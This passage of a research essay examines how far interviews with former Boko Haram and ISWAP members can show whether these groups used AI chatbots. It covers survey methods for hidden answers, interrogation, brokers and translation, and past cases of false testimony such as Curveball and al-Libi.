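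Speakers can also credit a new tool with gains that had other causes, such as experience, which builds up gradually and is harder to notice than the arrival of a chatbot. Groups that turn to a tool after a defeat, as ISWAP reportedly did, are especially likely to make this mistake. Suppose a unit normally succeeds in four raids out of ten but has a bad spell in which only one in ten succeeds. Its commanders then start using AI, and the rate returns to four in ten. Nothing may have changed except their luck, but everyone involved remembers that results improved after AI arrived.

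If AI gave bad advice about explosives, some of the people who followed it may not have survived to be interviewed, so researchers would hear about a larger share of the successes than of the failures.

### How indirect questions hide an answer

Researchers have measured sensitivity bias mainly by surveying civilians. They estimate how many people conceal something by comparing answers to a direct question with answers to a question designed to protect the respondent.

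One such design is the list experiment. Blair and colleagues illustrate it with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. Researchers read one randomly chosen group a list of four ordinary campaign experiences, such as seeing posters nearby or discussing the campaign with a chief. Respondents said how many had happened to them, without saying which. Another group heard the same list plus a fifth item, receiving money from a party or politician. Because the groups were random, they should have had similar experiences on average, so any difference between their average counts should come from the extra item.

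Based on the counts that Blair and colleagues reprint, the control group averaged 1.73 items, and the group whose list also included receiving money averaged 1.93. The difference of 0.20 implies that about 20% of voters received money. An answer of "three" did not reveal whether someone had taken money. The protection fails at the extremes, though, and 12 people in the second group revealed that they had taken money by answering "five".

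The method is also imprecise. A third group's list included voting for a party because of its money, and the same calculation puts this at about 23%. Money cannot have swayed more voters than received it, so the gap must come from chance or from respondents counting carelessly. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. If the same assumptions held for Juelich's 27 interviewees, the standard error (how far chance alone typically moves an estimate) would be about 36 percentage points, too large for the method to be useful.

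A randomised-response question uses chance to hide a respondent's true answer. *Civilians and the Strategic Use of Information During Conflict in Resource-Rich Territory* (Blair and Imai, 2013) reproduces the instructions from a survey in Nigeria's Niger Delta. The interviewer turned away while the respondent rolled a die. Respondents had to say "no" if they rolled a one, "yes" if they rolled a six, and the truth if they rolled two to five. An interviewer who heard "yes" could not tell whether it was the respondent's true answer or the result of rolling a six.

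The researchers know the odds of the die, so they can remove its effect from the total. If π is the true share of people whose honest answer is yes, the share who say yes is

*P* = 1/6 + (2/3)π, which gives π = (*P* − 1/6) ÷ (2/3).

If 34 people in 100 say yes, about 17 of them did so because they rolled a six. The other 17 are among the roughly 67 who answered honestly, so the estimate is 26%.

### What the measurements found

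Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017. They analysed 264 of them, from 92 papers, in which the researchers had expected misreporting and had also asked the question directly. The gap between the list experiments and the direct questions was usually below 10 percentage points. Respondents under-reported vote buying by about 8 points on average across 19 studies. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias on racial, religious and sexual prejudice. The average gap was 3.5 points across all 196 studies in which researchers expected people to hide something, according to a later *Errata* that corrected several figures in the text without changing the conclusions.

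Fear of a government produced larger distortions. In 21 studies, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14 points, and by as much as 43 in one case. These respondents were members of the public, but they are more like defectors than Kenyan voters are, because the authorities who might learn their answers can also punish them.

The Niger Delta survey asked civilians whether they had known any militants during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, as a relative, a friend or someone they spoke to at least weekly. The militants were fighting over the region's oil, in a different conflict from Boko Haram's. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) uses the survey to illustrate its statistical methods. The public data file, *Nigeria Randomized Response Survey Experiment on Social Connections to Armed Groups* (2024), contains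 responses from 2,457 people. Blair and Imai explain that the survey sampled communities near former militant camps or places where saboteurs had damaged oil facilities, so its results do not describe Nigerians in general.

In slides titled *Addressing Incentives to Conceal*, Zhou (2019) reports that an estimated 26% of respondents knew a militant, while less than 10% said so when asked directly. Zhou describes the 26% as civilians who "collaborate" with militants, but the question was about knowing one, and a person can have a militant cousin without helping him. The estimate is also uncertain, since Blair and Imai's earlier working paper estimated 38% for the same question.

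The difference between 10% and 26% understates how often people lied, because only those who knew a militant had anything to hide. If 26% knew one and 10% admitted it, more than 60% of those with a connection denied it. Denial at that rate would distort interviews with former members more than surveys of the public. A public survey can be only a few points off even when most people with a secret keep it, because few people have one. If everyone in a sample had taken part in attacks and 60% denied it, the result would be wrong by 60 points.

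The estimate depends on respondents following the instructions. Zhou notes that some people who roll a six may refuse to say "yes" for fear of seeming to confess, which would make the estimate too low. Confusion would usually raise a low estimate, since people who answer at random say "yes" about half the time. *Pouring water into wine* reports a test of this problem with a related technique that asked whether people had given blood. More people said they had when asked indirectly than when asked directly, even though they had no reason to hide it. In the Niger Delta, however, if the true share were 10%, about four in ten respondents would have had to answer at random to produce 26%. Confusion probably explains at most part of the gap.

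Researchers have also tested the technique against a known result. Zhou describes a study of Mississippi's 2011 vote on a "personhood" amendment, an anti-abortion measure, that compared survey answers with the official count. Direct questions understated the "no" vote by more than 20 points. Indirect questions came closer, and randomised response came closest. But *Defection Denied*, a study of the insurgency in Dagestan, notes that indirect questions "create incentives to reveal but do not remove incentives to conceal". They also cannot reach people who refuse to take part.

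*The Prospects for Remote Assessment* (Torres Munguía, Bukar and colleagues, 2023), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, tested whether the interviewer's presence affects answers. It compared 687 face-to-face interviews with 913 telephone interviews in and around Maiduguri, in Boko Haram's region of northeast Nigeria. The respondents were residents, not a sample of former members. One question asked how long it would take them to put a friend who wanted to join an armed group, such as Boko Haram, in touch with someone who could help. The answers did not differ significantly between the two methods, and no more than 1.3% of people refused any of the five sensitive questions.

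Drug use was the exception, with 10.7% admitting it by telephone and 6% in person. The telephone figure was closer to a national survey's estimate of 11 to 12% for the state. Torres Munguía and colleagues suggest that contempt for drug users made it harder to admit drug use face to face, and conclude that both methods can produce accurate data.

Their comparison shows only that the telephone made no difference, not that people were honest about Boko Haram. The four conditions for sensitivity bias suggest why that might happen even if people lied. A telephone call removes the person sitting opposite, which matters to someone ashamed of taking drugs. But someone with a contact in Boko Haram worries about soldiers or the group itself, and may feel no safer from either on the telephone. The interviewers had also met these respondents in person more than a year earlier, which probably increased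 trust in both kinds of interview.

The study closest to armed group testimony is *Measuring the measurement error* (Blattman, Gonwa and colleagues, 2014), which covers 999 poor young men in the slums of Monrovia, Liberia. Many lived by petty crime, and 38% of the sample had belonged to an armed group during the country's civil wars. The researchers randomly chose about 7% of more than 4,000 follow-up surveys and sent trained Liberian staff to check the answers. Over ten days, a staff member visited each selected man four times, talked with him for hours, watched him in public and spoke to his friends and family. Without knowing his survey answers, the staff member then judged whether he had done six things in the previous two weeks.

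The two records matched in roughly 75% of cases, and more often for theft and marijuana use. The men spoke openly about both. In the follow-up surveys, 22% admitted stealing in the past two weeks and 48% admitted using marijuana. Blattman and colleagues concluded that the men most involved in such behaviour felt the least stigma about it. A similar effect could make former fighters frank about violence that would horrify the interviewer.

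The men were less accurate about ordinary spending. They under-reported paying to charge their phones and to watch films or matches in video clubs. The researchers suggest that some wanted to look poor enough for future aid, while others forgot. An interviewer who expected lies only about crime would have missed this. The same could happen in interviews about AI use, where someone hoping to qualify for aid might not admit to owning a laptop or paying for a subscription.

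Blattman and colleagues warned against citing their work as evidence that high-risk groups generally report accurately. In the 2015 version of their paper, they reported that men who had not received the programme's therapy under-reported sensitive behaviour relative to those who had. In the published version, however, they described under-reporting of most sensitive behaviours as low and unrelated to which help the men had received (Blattman, Jamison and colleagues, 2016).

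Even a firm result would have covered only what each man had done himself in the past two weeks, in a city where staff could watch him. A former fighter's account of how his group used chatbots in 2024 is about what other people did years earlier, in places the researcher could not visit.

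## How do detention, brokers and translation change what is said?

An account passes through other people before it reaches the reader, and each of them can change it. In an invented example, a technician in an ISWAP camp in 2024 types a question about a broken water pump into a chatbot while a guard watches. The guard later surrenders, and a soldier asks him what equipment the group had. Months later, a broker tells him that a researcher is interested in AI and introduces them. The guard says in Hausa that someone asked the phone and the pump worked again. The interpreter translates this as "we asked the AI and it fixed the pump". The researcher writes "AI used for repairs" in her notebook, and in her article, a former fighter explains that AI repaired the group's equipment.

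Although nobody in this story lied, the account now includes the words "we" and "AI" and leaves out the technician and any mechanical work he did. Readers cannot tell that the speaker was a bystander.

The same people can also improve an account. The soldier's questions may bring back something the guard had forgotten, a broker who knows the area can correct a place name, and a careful interviewer would ask who typed the question. But if memory, broker, interpreter, interviewer, transcript and choice of quotation each independently had a 90% chance of preserving that detail, it would survive all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

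### Questioning in custody

All interrogators hold power over a detainee, but they use it differently. An accusatorial interrogator assumes guilt and presses for a confession, perhaps by exaggerating the evidence or hinting at leniency. An information-gathering interrogator builds a working relationship with the detainee, asks for a full account and then uses evidence to test it.

Much of the field evidence on rapport comes from the psychologist Laurence Alison and a team at the University of Liverpool, who studied recordings of UK police questioning terrorism suspects. They built a scoring system called Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques (ORBIT). In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013) applied it to 418 videos of 58 interrogators, totalling 288 hours. They scored how far interrogators used five habits from motivational interviewing,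 a counselling method for people who are unsure about changing. The habits were giving the suspect choices, accepting his views without judgement, adapting as his account developed, showing empathy and drawing out his own thoughts. The team also scored how the interrogator and suspect treated each other and how much useful information the suspect gave, which they called the interview yield.

Suspects cooperated more with interrogators who used these habits, and cooperative suspects gave more information. Even slight counterproductive behaviour by an interrogator made suspects more difficult and reduced the information they gave. CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews*, the team's summary for a British security research centre, gives the number of suspects as 29. If it refers to the same recordings, each suspect appeared on about 14 tapes, so a few talkative or stubborn people could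 have strongly influenced the results.

A later study of more people, *The Right to Silence and The Permission to Talk* (Surmon-Böhr, Alison and colleagues, 2020), analysed 804 tapes of 75 suspects. Skills such as summarising what suspects had said and not fighting their resistance again led to more engagement and information, while approaches contrary to the method had a strongly negative effect. *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* reports that the team also found suspects less likely to answer "no comment", retract statements or claim not to remember under rapport-based questioning.

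Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked interrogators and, separately, 30 detainees to recall one interrogation each. The British Psychological Society reports that, in these accounts, disclosure was 14 times more likely to come early in the session when the interrogator had built rapport. That figure is also based on testimony, so it has the usual problems of memory.

These studies measured how much suspects said, not how much of it was true. All the suspects in the 2013 study were later convicted, so it cannot show how an innocent person responds to either style. Experimenters can avoid this problem by staging the wrongdoing, so that they know who is guilty. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 29 such experiments. The review relied on experiments because, according to its published protocol,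 field studies cannot establish actual guilt and so cannot separate true confessions from false ones.

Accusatorial questioning produced more false confessions than information-gathering questioning, with an odds ratio of 4.41. If five in a hundred innocent people confessed under information-gathering, that ratio implies about 19 would under accusatorial questioning, with a margin of error from roughly 9 to 37. The accusatorial approach did not produce more true confessions. Most participants were college students in the United States with little at stake, and a prisoner who fears a beating may confess more readily.

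In the experiments, people admitted to their own acts, whereas an AI misuse assessment mostly needs a description of what a group did. The risk of a false statement carries over when the interrogator supplies the content. A frightened detainee who is repeatedly asked which chatbot his commander used may eventually pick one, and someone watching the recording later may not notice that he guessed. Catlin and colleagues describe a test in which prisoners recorded one true confession and one invented one. Police officers were more confident than students in telling them apart but no more accurate, and both groups did poorly. Rapport gives a detainee less reason to invent something to end the session, though he may also want to please an interrogator who has treated him well.

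### Inside the defection programmes

Operation Safe Corridor is the Nigerian programme for former members of Boko Haram and ISWAP whom military intelligence considers low-risk. *Journeys Through Extremism* (Khalil, Iwara and Zeuthen, 2022) describes how the programme selects them. Many people who surrender go first to Giwa Barracks in Maiduguri, where officers sort them into three categories. Those they consider innocent go home or to a camp for displaced people, low-risk people go to a centre at Mallam Sidi, in Gombe State, for schooling, job training and counselling, and high-risk people go to the judicial system. The barracks is notorious for false confessions extracted through violence, and some interviewees said they had spent up to five years there.

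Conditions like these give people still more reason to appear powerless. Earlier research for USAID, the American aid agency, had found that about half the programme's clients had been forced to join. When Khalil and colleagues arrived in March 2022 to study how members' attitudes had changed, the managers said that everyone in the current group, with one obvious exception, had been forced to join. The researchers therefore had to redesign their study on the first day.

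They suspected that officials had narrowed the entry rules. People who surrendered may also have learned which story would get them admitted, since the programme had broadcast former members' stories by radio and some former clients telephoned people still in the group. Still, interviewees did not present themselves only as helpless. One said that his teacher had taken his whole class into the bush to join, and that he himself was later promoted for bravery and commanded thirty men.

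For AI, sorting people by risk matters as much as the incentive. Officers might well classify the staff of a specialist AI unit as high-risk, so an interviewer at Mallam Sidi would meet few of them, and any who had got through the screening would have reason to keep quiet. Khalil and colleagues note that outsiders know little about the military base at Kainji, which handles high-risk people, or about Sulhul, an initiative that encourages commanders to bring over entire units. A researcher would probably have a better chance of finding someone who had put a commander's questions to a chatbot at Kainji or through Sulhul.

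Programme staff helped choose the 13 men whom Khalil and colleagues interviewed, and sat in on much of the questioning. The researchers therefore relied heavily on other sources for their account of the programme itself. They also reassured interviewees about the purpose of the study and asked questions to test their answers. However, they had no access to the case files and acknowledged that they could not check the personal stories against other sources.

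For *Is Education Haram?*, Bukar, Hoechner and colleagues met former members in guesthouses, in camps for displaced people and on a university campus. They promised not to pass anything to the state, said they did not want incriminating information, and checked answers with people they trusted where they could. The programme's staff were not in the room, but most interviewees had already been through prison or rehabilitation and had told their stories to officials there.

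Convicted members had incentives of their own. In December 2015 Ini Dele-Adedeji, a Nigerian doctoral student, interviewed men in Kuje prison in Abuja, where the government had just suspended an EU-funded deradicalisation scheme whose participants lived better than other inmates. Dele-Adedeji (2021), in *Scarcity in the Study of Boko Haram in Nigeria*, recalls that some interviewees asked him to beg the government to continue it. He had introduced himself as a student, but they evidently hoped he had influence. Inmates who wanted the scheme to survive had reason to present themselves as proof that it worked.

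Officials' labels can mislead too. A prisoner at Kuje whom the authorities had labelled a Boko Haram member told Dele-Adedeji that he was a Christian and a former policeman who had sold the group weapons. Such a man might know a lot about its arms purchases but nothing about its technicians' work. The problem is larger in the "Borno Model", the state government's scheme for handling the mass surrenders since 2021. Its caseload reportedly passed 93,000 people by early 2023, most of them said to be farmers from occupied land, and bicc found that screening on that scale had been largely impossible.

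Some people also go through more than one programme, which bicc calls "double-dipping". Some of its respondents had taken part in three different processes. The same person could appear in separate studies in Nigeria, Niger and Cameroon, and an assessor would then count one witness as three.

### One broker, many interviews

Outside the programmes, researchers usually depend on brokers. In *Exploring the Backstage*, Maria Eriksson Baaz and Mats Utas (2019) argued that brokers in insecure places control both access to people and the flow of knowledge from them, and that published research seldom describes what the brokers did. A broker often explains the project before the researcher arrives, and can leave out a man with an awkward story without the researcher knowing.

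Dele-Adedeji spent six months in northern Nigeria between 2013 and 2015. One assistant, a Kano man with many acquaintances, arranged and translated interviews, told him where to look for material and judged which places were too dangerous. Dele-Adedeji also obtained, through the assistant, an unsigned letter that Boko Haram had supposedly distributed, but he acknowledged that opportunists could have written it in the group's name. The assistant's knowledge made the research possible, but a researcher in this position has few ways to notice when the assistant misjudges a person or misunderstands an answer.

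Ilmari Käihkö's *On Brokers, Commodification of Information and Liberian Former Combatants* (2019) describes how ex-combatants' information came to be sold to visiting researchers. If visitors to Maiduguri start asking for people from the AI units, someone will probably offer to find them for a fee.

Courtesy bias is the effect that wanting to please a visitor has on people's answers. Sarah Parkinson's *(Dis)courtesy Bias* (2022) argues that journalists and aid workers also interview people who live close to political violence, in much the same way researchers do, and that this affects what those people tell researchers. The Kuje prisoners' appeal to Dele-Adedeji fits her argument.

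Bukar and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to rule out courtesy bias. Former members said that Western education was useful, and several later asked the lead interviewer for help with their own studies, which suggests that they meant it. But she was an academic, some of the interviews took place on her campus, and few people would tell a lecturer there that schooling is worthless.

The number of interviews can also make a sample look broader than it is. Bukar and colleagues began with contacts among local vigilantes and then asked interviewees to suggest others, a method called snowballing. This is sensible where people are suspicious of strangers. But if a broker introduces a former driver, the driver brings four men who escaped with him, and one of those men brings his old commander, even twenty interviewees may all come from the same camp.

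Former members also spend a long time together after leaving. Most of Khalil and colleagues' interviewees had fled in groups of five to twenty, and two said that more than a hundred people had escaped with them. Leaders can also keep their influence in prison. A worker on the Kuje scheme told Dele-Adedeji that he first won over the Boko Haram leaders there, who then persuaded their followers to join. If fifteen out of twenty interviewees describe the same AI training course, they may all have attended it, or they may have heard about it from one person during their escape or from a commander in prison.

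Using several brokers who do not know one another reduces this risk, and a record of who introduced whom at least makes it visible.

### Interpreters and changing accounts

International criminal tribunals have produced unusually good evidence on how accounts change, because lawyers there can compare a witness's testimony with earlier statements. In *Grave Crimes and Weak Evidence* (2017), Nancy Combs, a law professor at William & Mary, examined 342 prosecution witnesses in 19 cases at the tribunal for Rwanda. An investigator had interviewed each of them before trial and drafted a written statement, and some had also testified in other cases. In court, 67% contradicted an earlier account in some way, and nearly 50% did so seriously. In three Sierra Leone trials, 54%, 53% and 35% of witnesses had serious inconsistencies in their accounts. Some witnesses at the tribunals described a defendant's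 central part in a crime but had not mentioned him at all in their earlier statements.

Interpretation explains some of the inconsistencies in testimony. In *Fact finding without facts* (2010), a summary of her earlier book, Combs notes that virtually every witness to the events needed an interpreter. Many also lacked the schooling to read maps, tell the time or answer questions about dates and distances. *Of Inconsistencies and Their Explanations* (Combs, 2010) lists translation errors among the causes. A mistake could enter when the investigator took the statement, when he wrote it up or when the witness spoke in court.

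Lying also explains some of the inconsistencies, but it is hard to distinguish from communication problems. Combs points out in William & Mary Law School's interview *Combs Explores International Criminal Justice in the Absence of Facts* that a witness caught in a contradiction can blame the interpreter. By 2017 her data had led her to think that defence lawyers may have been right that serious inconsistencies usually reflect false testimony. Inconsistencies were far rarer at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where witnesses were on average much better educated, which could mean that communication problems matter more than her conclusion allows. But that tribunal also had more documents and forensic evidence, which make lying riskier.

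Courts have developed ways to handle cultural differences between witnesses and staff, but Combs (2026) argues in *Cultural competence amidst evidentiary transformations* that culture still matters.

Her witnesses were testifying under oath about massacres, so her percentages do not transfer to former fighters describing a chatbot. In both cases, though, a reader needs two accounts to spot a contradiction between them. A study that interviews each person once gives readers only one account, which looks consistent because they have nothing to compare it with. Even if a researcher repeats the interviews, the same interpreter may make the same mistake each time. An interviewer can avoid some problems with dates by asking whether something happened before or after Ramadan, a harvest or a well-known battle.

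### What a speaker might mean by "AI"

In Hausa, *waya* is a phone and *na'ura* is a machine or device. Hausa also has a formal term for AI, *ƙirƙirarriyar basira*, roughly "created intelligence", but the guard in the water pump example may never have used it. If he says that someone asked the *na'ura*, an interpreter who knows the researcher is studying AI may well translate the word as "AI". A Kanuri speaker may borrow a Hausa or English word, and if the researcher's interpreter does not speak Kanuri, a second one has to help. Khalil and colleagues had to use a translator from Operation Safe Corridor for their one interview in Kanuri.

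Hausa also has an impersonal pronoun. *An tambayi na'ura* means roughly "someone asked the machine", and an interpreter may put it into English as "they asked", "we asked" or "the machine was asked". That choice can make hearsay sound like first-hand testimony, or the reverse.

The tool could be any of several things, but a speaker without technical vocabulary can still describe what happened when someone used it.

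| What the speaker may mean | What they would probably remember | A question that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | A full answer, then a second question that built on the first | When the answer was no good, what did you do next? |
| A search engine | A list of websites to open | What was on the screen after you asked? |
| A voice assistant | A short spoken reply, or a command carried out, such as a phone call | Could it do anything besides answer? |
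| An app with one purpose | A single job, such as translating or editing pictures | What else could you use it for? |
| A person in a group chat | A delay, and a name or number beside the reply | How long did the answer take, and who sent it? |

One question is rarely enough to establish which tool a speaker used, because the tools overlap. People can speak to chatbots as well as type, search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links, and Meta AI works inside WhatsApp, where members may also have been messaging a human expert. Interviewers learn more if they let the speaker describe the scene before anyone mentions "AI". They can also show pictures of several screens, including one from a tool the group could not have had. A speaker who claims to recognise that one too is probably guessing.

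It also matters whether the speaker could read the screen. Of the 45 former members whom Bukar and colleagues spoke to, 27 had only religious education. Some people with that background read Arabic script but not the Latin letters used in most chatbot conversations. A guard who stood beside the technician and could not read the answer can report seeing a phone used, but his account of the answer is hearsay from the technician.

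If the answers stay vague, an assessor should record "a tool on a phone, type unknown" and not count it as chatbot use.

### From notes to print

How an interviewer records a conversation determines whether anyone can check the interpreter's choices later. Khalil and colleagues took extensive notes and made no recordings, because they wanted people to speak freely. Dele-Adedeji used a notebook and pen, and promised not to publish names. Both had good reasons, since a recording can identify a speaker to the army or to the group he left. But English notes keep only the interpreter's version, so a second translator has nothing to compare it with. Writing down a few key words in the original language, such as *na'ura*, would preserve some of the original wording without capturing the speaker's voice.

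The researcher then chooses what to publish. Dele-Adedeji decided not to use the views of a man who had been close to Boko Haram's founder, because the man expressed sympathy for a massacre of more than forty school pupils. He thought the remarks drew on conspiracy theories and would hurt the victims' relatives. His decision was defensible, and he disclosed it, which few researchers do. Journalists then choose from what the researcher has published, and a boast about chatbots is easier to quote than a fighter's account of asking one a question and getting no useful reply.

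## What do past cases of false and accurate testimony show?

Outsiders rarely learn whether a former fighter's account was true, but in the six cases below, later investigations or events at least partly settled the question. Two of the speakers were not proven members of an armed group. Curveball was an Iraqi engineer, and Shehroze Chaudhry eventually admitted to lying about his past. But officials and editors judged both men much as they judge defectors, and made mistakes that an assessor of AI misuse could repeat.

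### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

An Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum told German intelligence that Iraq had built plants on trucks and railway wagons to make biological weapons. US agencies knew him by the codename Curveball. He said there were seven plants, that one had begun production as early as 1997, and that he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers.

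The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Silberman-Robb Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the intelligence failures over Iraq. American agencies had previously judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 they stated with "high confidence" that it did. Curveball was their main reason for the change. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated his claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003, weeks before the invasion. The claims also affected judgements about chemical weapons. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about these came from their confidence about biological weapons.

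The DIA branch that handled Curveball's reports never tried to vet him. Its staff saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts should judge the source. Analysts checked whether his designs were technically feasible and fitted earlier intelligence. An engineer could pass both tests with a false story, because the tests showed only that such plants were possible. An assessor who asks only whether a chatbot could have given the answer a fighter describes likewise learns only that the account is possible.

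The Germans would not let the Americans question him, and one reason they gave was that he did not speak English. One US official who met him briefly in May 2000 for a medical evaluation noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report described how his words reached Washington. He spoke in English and Arabic, an interpreter translated this into another European language, and DIA officers translated the result back into English. A CIA analyst said this process had caused some misunderstandings.

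Three other sources seemed to support him. The first, another asylum seeker, withdrew his account in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein, and passed a DIA polygraph test. The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, so analysts used it again in the October estimate and Powell's speech. The third reported that Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. Policymakers read that the judgement rested on "multiple sensitive sources" and could not tell that one man had supplied about 100 reports and the other three had supplied one each.

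Satellite images did not support him either. They showed buildings where he had said they would be, which analysts counted in his favour, but analysts could find no mobile plants there. Two foreign intelligence services pointed out in 2001 that a wall at one important site blocked the route he said the trailers took. Analysts set the problem aside, and some suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. A CIA memo of December 2002 also cited American contractors who had supposedly reproduced his design and found that it worked. The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that they had apparently produced only drawings (Aftergood, 2006, *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*).

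After the invasion, investigators learned from Curveball's former supervisors that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme began. Travel records showed he was abroad during the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports. It suspected he had lied to win permanent asylum. One CIA officer had already noted in December 2002 that Curveball became less helpful once he no longer needed help with resettlement.

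Curveball's exact claims are unclear. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior German officials said that he had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them, and that the Americans had exaggerated. American records of the 1998 accident are hard to reconcile with this, and officials in each country had reason to blame the other. In December 2003, the DIA officer who had been responsible for the reports told the Senate committee that Curveball had never said his project produced biological agents. He then corrected himself, explaining that he had misread some reports in his haste.

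The travel records and the supervisors would have exposed Curveball, but American officials could hardly have asked the Iraqi government about him in 2001. They did have the picture of the wall. His German handlers could have shown it to him, with no American in the room, and asked how the trailers got past the wall.

### Al-Libi and the training in Iraq

Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan captured in Pakistan in November 2001, told interrogators that Iraq had agreed to train two al-Qaeda associates in chemical or biological weapons. The central claim was hearsay even by his own account. He said the two men had left for Iraq and not returned, so he could not know whether they had received any training.

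The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) describes how the CIA reported al-Libi's claim. In June 2002, a CIA paper stated that Iraq had "provided" the training and omitted that al-Libi did not know the outcome. A September version restored that caveat but kept "provided". By January 2003, the CIA was writing that Iraq had "agreed to provide" training, which was closer to what he had said. But the following month, CIA director George Tenet told the committee in an open hearing that Iraq had provided it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the president and vice-president also repeatedly cited al-Libi's statements as credible without mentioning the doubts about them.

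DIA analysts raised those doubts in February 2002, soon after the CIA circulated the first report. They noted that al-Libi had not given details of the Iraqis involved, the materials or the location. They thought he was more likely to be misleading his questioners than to lack the details, and suspected him of describing scenarios that would keep them interested. In July they added that his information was second-hand.

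Al-Libi withdrew the claim in January 2004. He told CIA officers that American debriefers had threatened to hand him to another country's intelligence service, and that he had begun inventing information to avoid this and get better treatment. They transferred him anyway, to Egypt according to the Carnegie Endowment. He said that interrogators there asked about Iraq, which he knew nothing about, then shut him in a box about 50 centimetres square for some 17 hours and punched him for 15 minutes. He then told them that three al-Qaeda members had gone to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons. He used real members' names to help him remember the story and make it more believable. When they asked about biological weapons, he could not invent an answer because he did not understand the term.

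His withdrawal was also a detainee's statement, and he might have had reasons to make it. A US official quoted in HeraldNet's *Al-Qaida leader lied about training* said in August 2004 that agencies were still trying to work out which parts of his information were right. The withdrawal is more believable than the claim because nobody found support for the claim, either in occupied Iraq or from other detainees.

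Asking how al-Libi knew what he claimed would have been enough to show how little the claim could prove. Analysts had in effect asked this and recorded the answer, but officials repeated the claim without that answer or any description of how his interrogators had treated him.

### Chaudhry and "Caliphate"

Shehroze Chaudhry, a Canadian who called himself Abu Huzayfah, said he had joined Islamic State in Syria and carried out executions. He claimed to have stabbed one victim through the heart, according to The Click's *The Caliphate Conundrum* (2021). The New York Times made him a central character in "Caliphate", a 12-part podcast released in 2018. The podcast won a Peabody Award and was a Pulitzer Prize finalist, according to PBS's *'Caliphate' podcast didn't meet standards, The New York Times says* (2020).

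Chaudhry had told Canadian news outlets that he played no part in killings, according to Mediaite's *‘An Institutional Failing’*. The contradiction with his confession should have worried the newspaper, but it did not establish which version was false, since a man who had killed people would have good reason to deny it to journalists in his own country. A confession is also easier to believe than a denial because it usually harms the speaker, and this one exposed Chaudhry to a possible murder charge. But he confessed under a false name, which reduced that risk, and the confession gave him a leading part in a major documentary. An admission deserves extra trust only when the speaker expects to suffer for it and gains little by making it.

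The podcast's team could not adequately corroborate his account, but The New York Times released the series anyway. Several reports, including some in the Times itself, had cast doubt on the series before the newspaper acted, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

In September 2020 Canadian police arrested Chaudhry and charged him with perpetrating a terrorist hoax. The newspaper then spent more than two months reviewing his story and found "a history of misrepresentations" and no corroboration of the atrocities (Washington Examiner). The newspaper's editors wrote that they should have removed the material about him "in the absence of firmer evidence" (Podcaster News, 2020). Dean Baquet, the executive editor, told NPR in an interview carried by Delaware Public Media that this amounted to a retraction of the parts about Chaudhry. He also said the review had found no attempt by the podcast's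 team to deceive anyone.

In October 2021 Chaudhry admitted that he had lied, and Canadian authorities dropped the charge. He benefited from that admission too, so the review's failure to corroborate his story is better evidence against it than the admission is.

The newspaper could usefully have checked where he was on the dates he described, using passport stamps, border records or someone who had met him in Syria. Evidence of the journey would not have confirmed the executions, because a person can travel to Syria and invent them. The newspaper also needed evidence of the killings before building a series around them.

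### Al-Fadl on the structure of al-Qaeda

Jamal al-Fadl, a Sudanese former member of al-Qaeda, testified in New York in February 2001 at the trial of four men over the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. In the extracts that the Middle East Forum published as *Trying Usama bin Ladin in Absentia*, he described an emir at the top of the group, a council of experienced members below him and several committees. He also told the authorities about al-Qaeda's businesses and training in Sudan.

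According to the introduction to al-Fadl's testimony excerpt in *The Meaning of Jihad* (2001), the prosecution's case rested on two long-term al-Qaeda members, al-Fadl and L'Houssaine Kherchtou. The jury found the four defendants guilty on 302 counts. Bergen (2001), in *The Bin Laden Trial*, thought the trial would probably remain the most comprehensive source on al-Qaeda.

Al-Fadl had obvious weaknesses as a witness. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *WMD Terrorism and Bin Laden* reports that the US government had spent about $945,000 on protecting and housing him, and that he had a long police record and a secret second marriage. The center still leaned towards believing him. It argued that a man with no connection to bin Laden would not have needed such an elaborate story to win a life in America, and that bin Laden and the Sudanese government had their own reasons to discredit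 him. Their motives are worth considering, but the first argument is weak, because Curveball also wanted to settle in a new country and he produced about 100 reports.

The trial gave better reasons to trust al-Fadl. He testified under oath, before lawyers with a strong motive to find mistakes. The jury heard dozens of witnesses over more than three months. If al-Fadl had invented the organisation's committees, Kherchtou, another insider who testified, would have been well placed to contradict him.

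In June 2004, staff of the 9/11 Commission similarly reported that bin Laden's organisation in Sudan had its own membership roster and committees overseeing its various functions. The staff may have drawn partly on al-Fadl's testimony, so their agreement with him may not be fully independent. Still, his outline held up after three years in which investigators had far more reason and opportunity to study al-Qaeda than before.

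He had also worked within the arrangements he described, but only during the group's years in Sudan, so his testimony was a weaker guide to al-Qaeda in 2001.

### Al-Mawla's interrogation reports

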